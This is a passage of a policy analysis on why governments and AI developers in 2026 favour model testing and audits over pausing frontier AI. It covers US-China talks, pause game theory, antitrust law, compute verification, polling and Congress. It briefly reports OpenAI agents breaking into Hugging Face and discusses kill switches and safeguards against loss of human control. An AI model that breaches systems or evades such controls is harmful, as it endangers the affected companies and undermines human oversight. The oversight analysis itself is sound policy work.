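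China's government wants to control what AI systems produce and to spread the technology throughout the economy. Its security assessments and registration rules serve the first aim. For the second, the State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set a target of more than 70 percent adoption for AI devices and agents by 2027. Officials would find it hard to defend a halt to development while pursuing that target. They still recognise frontier risks such as the loss of human control over AI, which China's cybersecurity standards committee covered in a framework published the following month.

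China also has a strategic reason to avoid a pause. As long as American companies lead, a pause would keep China in second place, and a worldwide pause would keep Europe behind both. The leading country's government fears losing its lead under a pause, and other governments fear never catching up, so governments with different positions and values can all prefer testing.

### The race as a reason not to slow down

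The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists keeping the United States the global leader in AI among the June order's purposes, along with strengthening cyber defence. Trump repeated the goal of AI leadership at a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen in November. According to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*, he called AI almost entirely positive, urged care with its few drawbacks, and said the United States would oppose any "globalist" regulation that might stifle it.

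Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a security argument for the same position. He said American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). On this view, staying ahead matters more as AI becomes more dangerous.

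Bessent's argument is strongest for dangers from someone else's AI. Better American models could help detect or repel a foreign cyberattack, but they would not necessarily be easier for their own makers to control. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July belonged to OpenAI, and the American lead did not prevent the break-in. The argument therefore deserves more weight if a government worries more about its rivals than about its own companies' systems.

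### The dialogue with China

Despite their competition, the US and China agreed in September 2026 to discuss the risks and benefits of AI and to open a channel for warning each other about incidents. They could not agree on a name for the talks. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI (2026)* quotes the White House calling them the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and China's State Council calling them the "AI Dialogue". Neither government's quoted statement mentions limits on development.

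Testing is on the agenda of the AI dialogue between the United States and China. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he expected the two countries to share good practice in evaluating advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), a report from the Russian state news agency Sputnik. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports his warning that neither country should have illusions about their differences.

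Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Bessent said afterwards that the leaders had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Both sides promised more cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. The details of the incident channel were still unsettled. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centers.

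The two governments can compare testing methods during such a dispute because neither has to slow its AI development or trust the other to do so. This cooperation is still limited, because detailed test results could reveal what a country's best models can do.

### Incidents can change priorities

A fair objection is that governments' priorities can change. Less than a year and a half after revoking Biden's order, Trump was asking companies for early access to their models. Cameron (2026), in *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, treated the June order as a major change of course. If one worrying model could shift the position of an administration hostile to regulation, a worse incident could shift it further.

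Later events only partly support this objection. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the administration finished its voluntary testing framework in August, weeks after AI agents had breached companies' systems. But the June order had already set a 60-day deadline, which fell at the start of August, so the breaches may have had little effect on the timing.

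The administration's response in the autumn was mixed. Crowell & Moring thought the White House had apparently gone "in the other direction" in September, when it endorsed corporate self-policing through the Accord. An order that would have formalized that approach by creating a self-regulatory body for frontier developers was drafted but then stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

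The Super Intelligence Force, which Trump set up in October, may lead to stricter rules. Its reported charter proposes examining whether the law should require laboratories to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. The force must also report on the possible harm of excessive regulation, and Sacks is one of its outside participants.

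The incidents of 2026 seem to have made officials want to know more about AI without making them much more willing to give up growth or the lead over China. The restrictions on Anthropic's models came closest to such a sacrifice, because officials held back particular products they thought dangerous. But Kahn reports that they did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's plans to widen access to GPT-5.5, although that model was almost as capable as Mythos. Something besides measured capability therefore seems to have decided which company had to wait.

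## Why is it hard for one company or country to pause first?

A company that pauses on its own loses income and falls behind its rivals. It also gains little safety, because a rival can still build the system it was worried about. A country that pauses alone has the same problem. As a result, all developers might carry on even if each would prefer that everyone paused.

### A game with two companies

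Suppose companies A and B must each choose to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The table shows A's score for each outcome, counting both profit and safety. B's scores are the same with the roles reversed.

| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | 3 | 0 |
| A races | 4 (or 2) | 1 |

In a simple model, two companies, A and B, each choose whether to race or pause, and higher scores are better. If B pauses, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pausing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pausing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B. Both therefore race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by pausing. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Promises to pause don't help, because each company does better by breaking its promise even if it is sure the other will keep its own.

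Now suppose that racing alone is worth only 2 to A, perhaps because A fears it would lose control of what it built. A then does best by copying B, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. If p is the chance that B pauses, pausing is worth an average of 3p to A, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Pausing is therefore better when p is above one half. At 40 percent, A averages 1.2 by pausing and 1.4 by racing. At 60 percent, it averages 1.8 by pausing and 1.6 by racing.

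Pausing first is harder when there are more rivals. If a pause helps a company only when all four of its rivals join, and each independently has an 80 percent chance of joining, the chance that all four join is about 41 percent.

The game the companies are playing depends partly on what they believe about AI. An executive who thinks the winner will make a fortune is in a prisoner's dilemma, while one who expects an unchecked race to end badly for everyone may be in a stag hunt. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI were competing for market dominance before share listings that could raise tens or hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research*. That competition would push the reward for racing alone up towards 4. Unlike A and B, real companies choose repeatedly and can watch each other, so they have more chance to build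 trust.

A testing rule changes the scores much less than a pause does. If an audit lowers a company's score by 0.05, it does so whether the rival pauses, races or skips its own audit. The company might still prefer to avoid the audit, but it doesn't have to guess what its rival will do before agreeing to it. The exception is a test that delays a release, because a rival can win customers in the meantime.

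### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need as they become more capable, used to include a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor and Transformer reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors.

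A company far enough ahead of its rival could pause alone and lose less, so pausing alone might score 0.5 instead of 0. In the stag hunt, it would then pause if it thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that its rival would pause too. If pausing alone scored above 1, it would pause whatever it expected its rival to do.

American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart or more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models, according to remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). A company's promise to pause only if it has a significant lead may therefore seldom apply. The company is also more likely to keep such a promise, because it would give up less by doing so.

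### Calls to slow down together

In July 2026 the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" called for tools to slow AI development, but not for an immediate halt. It is easier to support than the 2023 letter because a company or government can help build such tools without being the first to stop.

Amodei (2026) borrowed the phrase for his 12 September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because the Hugging Face breach suggested that a more capable swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the risks by studying them. He argued that an extra year or two now could make a serious failure much less likely, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

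The essay proposes three steps. Each frontier developer would give outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees, much as some bank supervisors work inside the banks they oversee. Developers in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed immediately to giving evaluators this access but left the limits on pace to be agreed with others. The game predicts this choice, although evaluators are also quicker to arrange.

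*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the proposal within hours. But they committed to much less than they endorsed. Altman promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk said that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Holding back releases would not stop the race to build more capable models.

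Mark Zuckerberg of Meta did not endorse the call. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, he argued that developers already have a strong reason to fix their models' behaviour because customers won't buy a dangerous product. The two governments that would matter most to a global agreement were no keener. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused and that China's Global Times called the essay an attempt to curb Chinese AI.

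By the end of November Anthropic had gone somewhat further alone, delaying the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect the model better against theft and make it behave more reliably as intended. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic was also testing a 14-day wait before a new frontier model could help develop its successor. Amodei wanted a law requiring every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

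So a company can move first, at least briefly. If the six weeks delayed the new model in the earlier worked example by the same amount of time, they would cost the company about $540 million, a large sum but not a threat to its survival. Not all rivals followed. Google released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei presented Anthropic's measures as experiments, not lasting commitments, and argued that self-regulation is not enough because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public.

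In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argued that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that AI has great benefits, and he believes companies can build it safely. Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, pressed him to say whether he would want an indefinite pause if it bound every relevant party. His answer would show whether he objects only to the risk that others would cheat or also to pausing itself. Someone who fears only cheating should welcome a pause that everyone kept, but Amodei's other two reasons would still apply, so solving the coordination problem might not win his support.

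### Could the companies agree among themselves?

Companies that don't want to slow down alone could agree to slow down together, but American competition law makes that risky. The Sherman Act forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A court could see a deal to slow development as an agreement to restrict output, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*.

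Much would then depend on how the court classified the deal. Under the rule of reason, it would weigh the deal's benefits against its harm to competition. If it saw the deal as a bare agreement to limit output, it would condemn it without weighing either, and Holland & Knight doubt that a safety motive would save it. They think companies would face much less legal risk if they funded safety research together while each set its own timetable. But that would not solve the coordination problem, because each company could still choose to race.

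Other lawyers disagree about how serious an obstacle antitrust law is. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe. John Bergmayer of the advocacy group Public Knowledge thinks the companies have hurt their case by talking about slowing down rather than stressing shared safety protocols, which would have slowed releases as a side effect.

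Europe has punished competitors for jointly holding back a technology. According to Clubic, the European Commission fined carmakers about $1 billion because, after working together on reducing emissions, they agreed not to do better than the law required. The case is only partly comparable to an AI pause, because the carmakers agreed to limit a public benefit, while AI developers would say they were limiting a public danger.

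Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Chris Lehane of OpenAI said that his company, Anthropic and Google did not need a waiver to talk about safety. They had already been talking for weeks and were reportedly working on an industry standards body, according to Business Today's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been discussing AI safety and risks*. Lehane and Amodei could both be right, because sharing safety research is much less likely to break antitrust law than agreeing on how fast to develop AI.

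The request for an antitrust waiver drew suspicion. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that seek both new regulation and an antitrust exemption. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, objected that a few commercially aligned companies should not write the rules under a waiver. Lawmakers also asked whether the waiver would strengthen the largest companies, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

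Officials left companies some room to cooperate. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the acting head of antitrust at the Justice Department, offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. He alluded to a 2014 policy statement that lets companies share technical information about cyber threats. That statement doesn't settle whether they may coordinate the speed of development or the timing of releases.

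Companies also lack more general guidance. *The "Safety" Cartel*, by aicentral, reports that the Biden administration withdrew the government's guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and that officials had not replaced them by July 2026. By October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, Koenig (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. In mid-November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, in *AI & Antitrust* (2026), was still asking contributors whether safety cooperation needed special protection.

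Antitrust law thus helps explain why companies invite in outside evaluators but don't agree to pause together. As Holland & Knight point out, a company can invite in an evaluator without consulting its rivals. But antitrust law doesn't explain why no government has ordered a pause, because companies that separately obey a law are not conspiring. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes Amodei calling regulation the most effective way to slow development because it also covers unwilling companies.

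### How would anyone know that a rival had stopped?

A country could order its own developers to pause, but it would want to know whether its rivals had done the same. Verification, which means checking that a company or country is keeping an agreement, can change the incentives to race. Suppose B has a chance d of detecting A's secret racing, and would then resume its own work in time to hold A's score down to 1. Racing alone gives A an average score of 4 − 3d. If d is above one third, A does better by keeping the agreement as long as B keeps it. If d is two thirds, racing alone gives A an average of 2, and the prisoner's dilemma has become a stag hunt. A also has less to fear from pausing, because it would probably notice if B cheated.

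*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways for countries such as the United States and China to check each other's compliance, assuming that a well-funded government might be trying to cheat. The table shows the main methods for confirming that no large training run is under way, and how ready Scher and Thiergart judged each to be in November 2024.

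| Method | How it works | Readiness in 2024 | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | Inspectors count the chips in data centers and install cameras | Usable at once | Countries must open their sites, and may hide chips elsewhere |
| Location checks | A chip shows roughly where it is by how fast it answers distant servers | Needs new chips or an added processor | Anyone who extracts the chip's secret key can fake its location |
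| Compute accounting | A data center logs its work and inspectors rerun part of it | Needs a data center that both sides trust | Rerunning the work could expose secrets |
| Activity monitoring | Inspectors use signs such as power consumption to tell training from other work | Difficult, but easier with temporary access to code | A government could disguise its training |
| Bandwidth limits | Groups of chips get connections fast enough to serve users but too slow to train together efficiently | Needs only minor changes to existing technology | Inspectors need physical access and must keep watching |
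| Secure processors | A tamper-proof device beside each chip records or restricts its work | One version could take under two years to design and test | The device must resist tampering by a government |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff tell inspectors about secret work | Well established in other fields | Staff may not know, or may be afraid to speak |

Most of these methods help only if inspectors know where the chips are. Scher and Thiergart thought tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret data centers, because so few companies make advanced chips.

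To verify a limit on training runs, inspectors would have to account for most of a large data center's computing time. Suppose an agreement bans training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and a data center has 100,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. The data center could reach that limit in about 29 days. To rule out a banned run over six months, inspectors would have to account for about 84 percent of its chip time. If a country could spread one run across ten such data centers, inspectors would have to account for more than 98 percent of the chip time at each one. Developers are getting better at distributing training this way, so inspectors may eventually have to monitor small sites too.

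The threshold would also go out of date. *The Closing Window* (Barnett 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. At the lowest estimate, a model that takes 10²⁶ calculations today might take a third of that in a year; at the highest, it might take less than 2 × 10²⁴. The agreement would have to lower its threshold repeatedly or restrict research into better methods, and checking what researchers are working on is harder than counting chips.

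Scher and Thiergart thought countries could probably verify many agreements even at short notice, if they were willing to give inspectors enough access to make up for missing technology. But they judged that the vast majority of verification methods needed years of research first. Barnett notes that if countries trusted none of the monitoring, they could switch off their chips and let inspectors confirm it. That would cut off income from existing AI products, making the pause far more expensive.

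Auditing a cooperating company is easier than verifying a pause. The company identifies its models, hands over documents and makes staff available, and nobody has to prove that no secret project is running elsewhere. If an auditor misses a flaw, audits of other companies are still as useful, but inspectors who miss one large training run may have missed what the pause was meant to prevent.

A company and a government can start an audit without first settling what every rival will do, although several problems can make audits less informative. Zvi says that developers have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. The American Conservative reports that Anthropic hired Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years, a sum large enough to raise doubts about independence. Governments testing each other's models would also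 have to confirm that they had been given the right model.

### The case for preparing now

Barnett, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI if they wait. Chips could spread to too many places to track, and developers could learn to train powerful models on small, unmonitored clusters. AI companies could gain political influence, and societies could come to depend on their products.

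Creating a catastrophically dangerous model would be the hardest change to reverse. A company may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. A model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, take up about one terabyte for the largest open models, which fits on a portable drive. Training also leaves many copies on different machines. Even a developer that deleted every copy might be unable to prove it to a rival government.

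Barnett thinks nobody can tell in advance when it will be too late, so governments should act early. They should track chips, keep chip manufacturing concentrated, fund research on monitoring, require reports on what models can do, and hold talks with China. None of these measures would stop development, and Barnett expects them to cost relatively little now.

Without an identifiable point of no return, it's hard to say what evidence would show that a government still had time. The paper is more convincing about the direction of change than about the deadline. Most advanced computing power is still in relatively few large data centers, but the number of chips in smaller countries is growing quickly and companies keep publishing research on distributed training. A government that doubts it will ever want a pause could still find some of these measures worthwhile.

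Supporters of a pause make a similar reply when critics say that nobody could verify one. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that combines limits built into chips, a global register of chips, checks on buyers and export controls. The team, which includes a member of the campaign group PauseAI, admits that several of the mechanisms, especially the hardware ones, are not ready. It sees this as a reason to start work, because a government that waited for an emergency would not have the tools. Scher and Thiergart add that good verification could itself encourage countries to reach an agreement. In the stag hunt, it would do so by making each side think the other is more likely to pause.

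Barnett points to the START treaties, under which Washington and Moscow accepted intrusive monitoring of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust. The treaties are evidence that rivals can agree to inspections when they want an agreement enough. But AI could be harder to inspect, because the same chips can do both ordinary commercial work and work that a treaty would ban.

### One country outside the agreement

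Leicht argues in *Press Play To Continue* that even good verification would not be enough, because a single country that refused to join could defeat a pause agreement. That country could attract the chips, money and researchers left idle elsewhere by the pause, and would have economic and political reasons to do so. If twenty countries could host frontier development and each had an independent 95 percent chance of taking part, the chance that all twenty would take part would be about 36 percent.

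Leicht also worries that politicians facing an election might pass a domestic pause and leave a treaty for later, because a treaty takes much longer to negotiate. AI development would then move beyond the reach of American voters. Bernie Sanders's data center moratorium bill tries to prevent this with strict export controls on chips, but Leicht replies that supply chains can move and that countries can pool the chips they already have.

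The damage one holdout could do depends on the country and the length of the pause. China could probably use even a short pause to narrow the American lead, so an agreement without China would do little for Washington. A small country with few chips would struggle to build a frontier AI lab in six months, particularly while a handful of factories make nearly all the advanced chips and most of those chips are in American data centers. Over several years, it could buy or smuggle more chips, and better training methods would reduce the number it needed. Barnett thinks that diplomatic or economic pressure, or the threat of force, might contain a few such countries. Leicht doubts that the United States has the influence to stop every defection.

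## Why has public support for slowing AI not become law?

Most Americans think AI is developing too fast, and in September 2026 roughly half said they would pause work on more powerful systems. Congress has passed neither a pause nor any milder rule for frontier developers. The polls don't show which policies people would count as slowing down, and one committee chair, one senator or the president can block a bill that most voters like.

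### What the polls measured

In a May 2026 Economist/YouGov poll, 71 percent of Americans said AI was moving too fast, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). In a poll of 2,140 adults by the Associated Press and the research center NORC on 24–28 September, 64 percent said the same, 27 percent thought the pace was about right and 8 percent wanted it faster, according to Interfax's *Большинство американцев выступают за замедление развития ИИ*. A September poll by Verasight found that 63 percent wanted to slow AI down and 5 percent to speed it up.

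Fewer people choose a pause. On 13–15 September the polling firm Public First (not the campaign group Public First Action) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in each of six Western countries for Politico. Respondents could choose between pausing development to reduce the risks, because AI was already good enough, and continuing it, because stronger systems would bring significant benefits. Support for a pause ranged from 45 percent in Germany to 51 percent in Britain, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*. IrtaFax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати* (2026) puts the share who wanted to continue at 31 to 40 percent. Americans who voted for Trump in 2024 favoured a pause by only 44 percent to 40.

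CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few of the 2,051 American adults YouGov surveyed on 16–18 September thought AI should be stopped completely. Most thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, which is hard to do while slowing down unless China slows down too.

Support therefore seems to shrink as proposals get stricter, much as it does among legislators. The comparison is rough because the pollsters asked different questions, and wording can matter more than sampling error. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults for the Future of Life Institute, had a margin of error of 2.2 points. The phrase "already good enough" in the Politico question, however, could attract people who are happy with current chatbots as well as those who fear future ones.

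The Politico question also did not specify how long a pause would last or what would happen if other countries kept developing AI. When the pollsters asked separately about competition, nearly half of Trump's voters said the United States should not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks. In the AP-NORC poll, 63 percent of Republicans worried about losing the AI race, compared with 36 percent of Democrats.

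Regulation in general is more popular than slowing AI. In Verasight's *March 2026 Variety Survey* (2026), 90 percent of 3,846 respondents wanted "some" or "significant" government regulation of AI. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites an Annenberg survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, thought the government had done too little. A legislator who votes for audits can claim to have responded to nearly all of these people. Audits might satisfy even people who say AI is moving too fast, since none of the questions about speed asked what should be done about it.

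### How much voters care

Voters can support slowing AI without caring enough to change their vote. Suppose 64 percent of a district's voters want AI development slowed, but only one in fifty of those supporters would switch candidates over it. The issue would then move about 1.3 percent of the vote, which could decide a close race but would not worry most incumbents.

Blue Rose Research (2026) found in March that 79 percent of voters were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI job losses, but that they did not see those losses as an immediate threat.

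By autumn, AI mattered more to voters. In a Quinnipiac University poll, more than seven in ten voters said they preferred candidates who backed stricter AI guardrails (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). In an NBC exit poll cited by Lau and colleagues, more than half of voters said that AI and data centers had weighed heavily on their choice. These polls are strong evidence that voters cared about something to do with AI. But the NBC question combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because they strain local electricity supplies, and "stricter guardrails" could mean almost any rule. The election gave new members of Congress a reason to act on AI, but it did not show that voters wanted a pause.

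### Where bills stop

Congress has many veto points, which are stages at which one person or group can stop a proposal. A bill normally has to clear a committee in each chamber, get floor time from each chamber's leaders, pass both chambers in the same form and win the president's signature. Opponents of most bills can also filibuster in the Senate, which blocks a final vote unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end debate.

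A bill must survive every stage to become law, so its opponents need to defeat it only once. If a bill had a 70 percent chance of surviving each of five stages, and the stages were independent, its chance of becoming law would be about 17 percent. When a bill to slow AI fails, companies can keep developing AI under existing law.

Committees slowed even a modest bipartisan package. The June draft of the Great American AI Act, from Representatives Obernolte and Trahan, ran to 269 pages and covered everything from teacher training to catastrophic risk. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that as many as eight House committees could have claimed jurisdiction over it. The sponsors split it up, and eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte called the process "frustratingly slow."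 The safety provisions went into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which was still waiting for a hearing.

House leaders also control the timetable. In September, 107 Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel a recess and hold a vote on AI safeguards. According to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026), Johnson had already signalled that the House would not act on AI before leaving for six weeks, and he warned Congress not to "smother American innovation".

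On 16 September, Republican Senator John Kennedy tried to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill at once unless a senator objects. The bill would require advanced models sold in the United States to have a company-controlled kill switch. Kennedy told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that any other AI bill would be "impossible" before the midterm elections.

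Republican Rand Paul objected that Congress should understand the technology better before imposing such a broad requirement, and asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, according to Anews. He proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause further delay.

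On 29 September, Democrat Mark Warner also sought unanimous consent to pass a bill that would give the government access to advanced models for 45 days before release. Republican Ted Cruz objected (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill*). His objection is very little evidence of how much support the bill had, because one senator can block such a request even if the other 99 are in favour.

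Cruz could also stop bills as chairman of the Commerce Committee. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reports that his negotiations with Democrat Amy Klobuchar over an AI safety bill had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said he was frustrated and that any markup, the session at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it, would have to wait until after the election. Senator Hawley's evaluation bill was still in Cruz's committee, and Hawley and his Democratic partner, Richard Blumenthal, were asking the leaders of Congress for a vote.

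Kennedy's bill would have left companies in control of the switch, and Warner's would have delayed a release by about six weeks at most. If bills this mild can fail, veto points help explain why Congress has passed no frontier AI law, but they are a weaker explanation for why evaluation rules do better than pauses elsewhere. Veto points hurt a pause more than an evaluation rule only if more people are willing to use them against the pause.

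### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act combines nearly every type of regulation less strict than licensing. Three Republicans and three Democrats introduced it on 23 July 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes tiers of duties that grow with a developer's size, with each tier adding to the duties of the tiers below it. The tiers take into account revenue and spending on AI development over the previous three years.

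| Developer | Who is covered | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Anyone who has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report on each new model's capabilities and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending | Publish and follow a safety plan; pass through an outside audit every year; report catastrophic risks, including from internal use |
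| Very large | Over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending | Hire a licensed verifier to assess safeguards continuously |

The yearly auditor checks whether a developer complies with its own plan. The verifier, a private body licensed by a new official in the Commerce Department, judges whether the plan and the safeguards reduce the danger enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A verifier could therefore fail a company for having a weak plan, even if the company had followed it fully. The Illinois audit law does not provide for this.

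A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the commerce secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90, or about four and a half months in total. The secretary would need a new finding to renew the final order. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

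This power could be used to pause a single model, based on evidence about that model. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day, slightly less than the $12.9 million that the new model in the earlier worked example would earn, but wilful defiance would also be a crime. The bill would also give an administration less freedom to improvise, because no other federal authority could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

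In return for these duties, the July text preempted new state obligations on developers for catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reports. Trahan's office named the California, New York and Illinois laws as the kind of statute this would displace.

Preemption drew most of the opposition. In June, 203 state legislators, 104 of them Democrats and 98 Republicans, asked Congress to remove it from the larger draft, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). Hendrix reports that the leaders of the House Democrats' own AI commission said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue". Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far* praised the draft's audit provisions as stronger than Illinois's but said House Democrats would probably oppose it, partly because they did not want to give Republicans a success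 before the midterms. Republican leaders were reportedly sceptical too.

The audits themselves had few opponents. Sam Liccardo, a Democrat who represents much of Silicon Valley, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside auditing. A bill can fail even when both sides accept its main provisions, if passing them requires a concession that one side refuses to make.

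After the election, Trahan changed her terms. On 19 November she released an outline that would let states keep or pass laws more protective than the federal one. It would also expand incident reporting and require developers to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported that the full text was still unpublished. Obernolte had not signed on.

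A federal floor, which lets states set stricter rules, answers the state legislators' objections. But it takes away much of what developers were getting, because a company could face federal duties and stricter ones in Illinois or California. Officials or judges would also have to decide which of two laws is "more protective", which is not obvious if one requires better audits and the other faster incident reports. Trahan may no longer need Republican votes in the House, but her bill would still need some in the Senate.

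### The votes in the new Congress

Democrats will have at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in January 2027. The table assumes every member votes and every Democrat supports the bill.

| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | 259 | 0 |
| End a Senate filibuster | 60 | 56 | 4 |
| Pass the Senate | 51 | 56 | 0 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 259 | 31 |
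| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 56 | 11 |

If the president would sign a bill, its supporters need four Republican senators, or one in eleven, to overcome a filibuster. If he would veto it, they need eleven Republican senators, or a quarter, and about 18 percent of House Republicans to override him. Senate Democrats could abolish the filibuster by a simple majority, but the president could still veto the bill.

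President Trump might sign an audit bill, but he almost certainly would not sign a general pause. On 29 September he promised never to hold back a technology that he expects to outdo the industrial revolution, according to The Korea Times' *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution* (2026). On the same day he signed the Accord, which endorsed outside auditors and raised the possibility of writing its commitments into law. He might still veto a compulsory audit, particularly one that left strict state laws in place.

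Some Democrats would also oppose a pause. If ten Democratic senators did, supporters would need 14 Republicans to end a filibuster and 21 to override a veto. They would have to replace each moderate Democrat they lost with a Republican, and Republican voters worry more about losing the AI race.

The new majorities can learn a good deal about AI companies without passing a law, because committees can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without 60 Senate votes or the president's signature. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats plan to investigate how AI companies disclose safety incidents. The structure of Congress therefore favours monitoring AI development over stopping it, even when no bill passes.

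But committee rivalries will outlast the change of majority. Hakeem Jeffries, who is expected to become speaker, had not ruled out a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions. More than two dozen members from both parties joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. The caucus can draft bills and advise colleagues, but it can't put anything to a vote.

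### Why states can move faster

A state government has fewer veto points than Congress. Most state legislatures can pass an ordinary bill by a simple majority, and in many states one party controls both chambers and the governor's office. Democrats won full control of six more states in November, according to Lau and colleagues. The tech trade group CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent. Those bills covered all kinds of AI subjects, so the figure is weak evidence of a frontier safety bill's chances.

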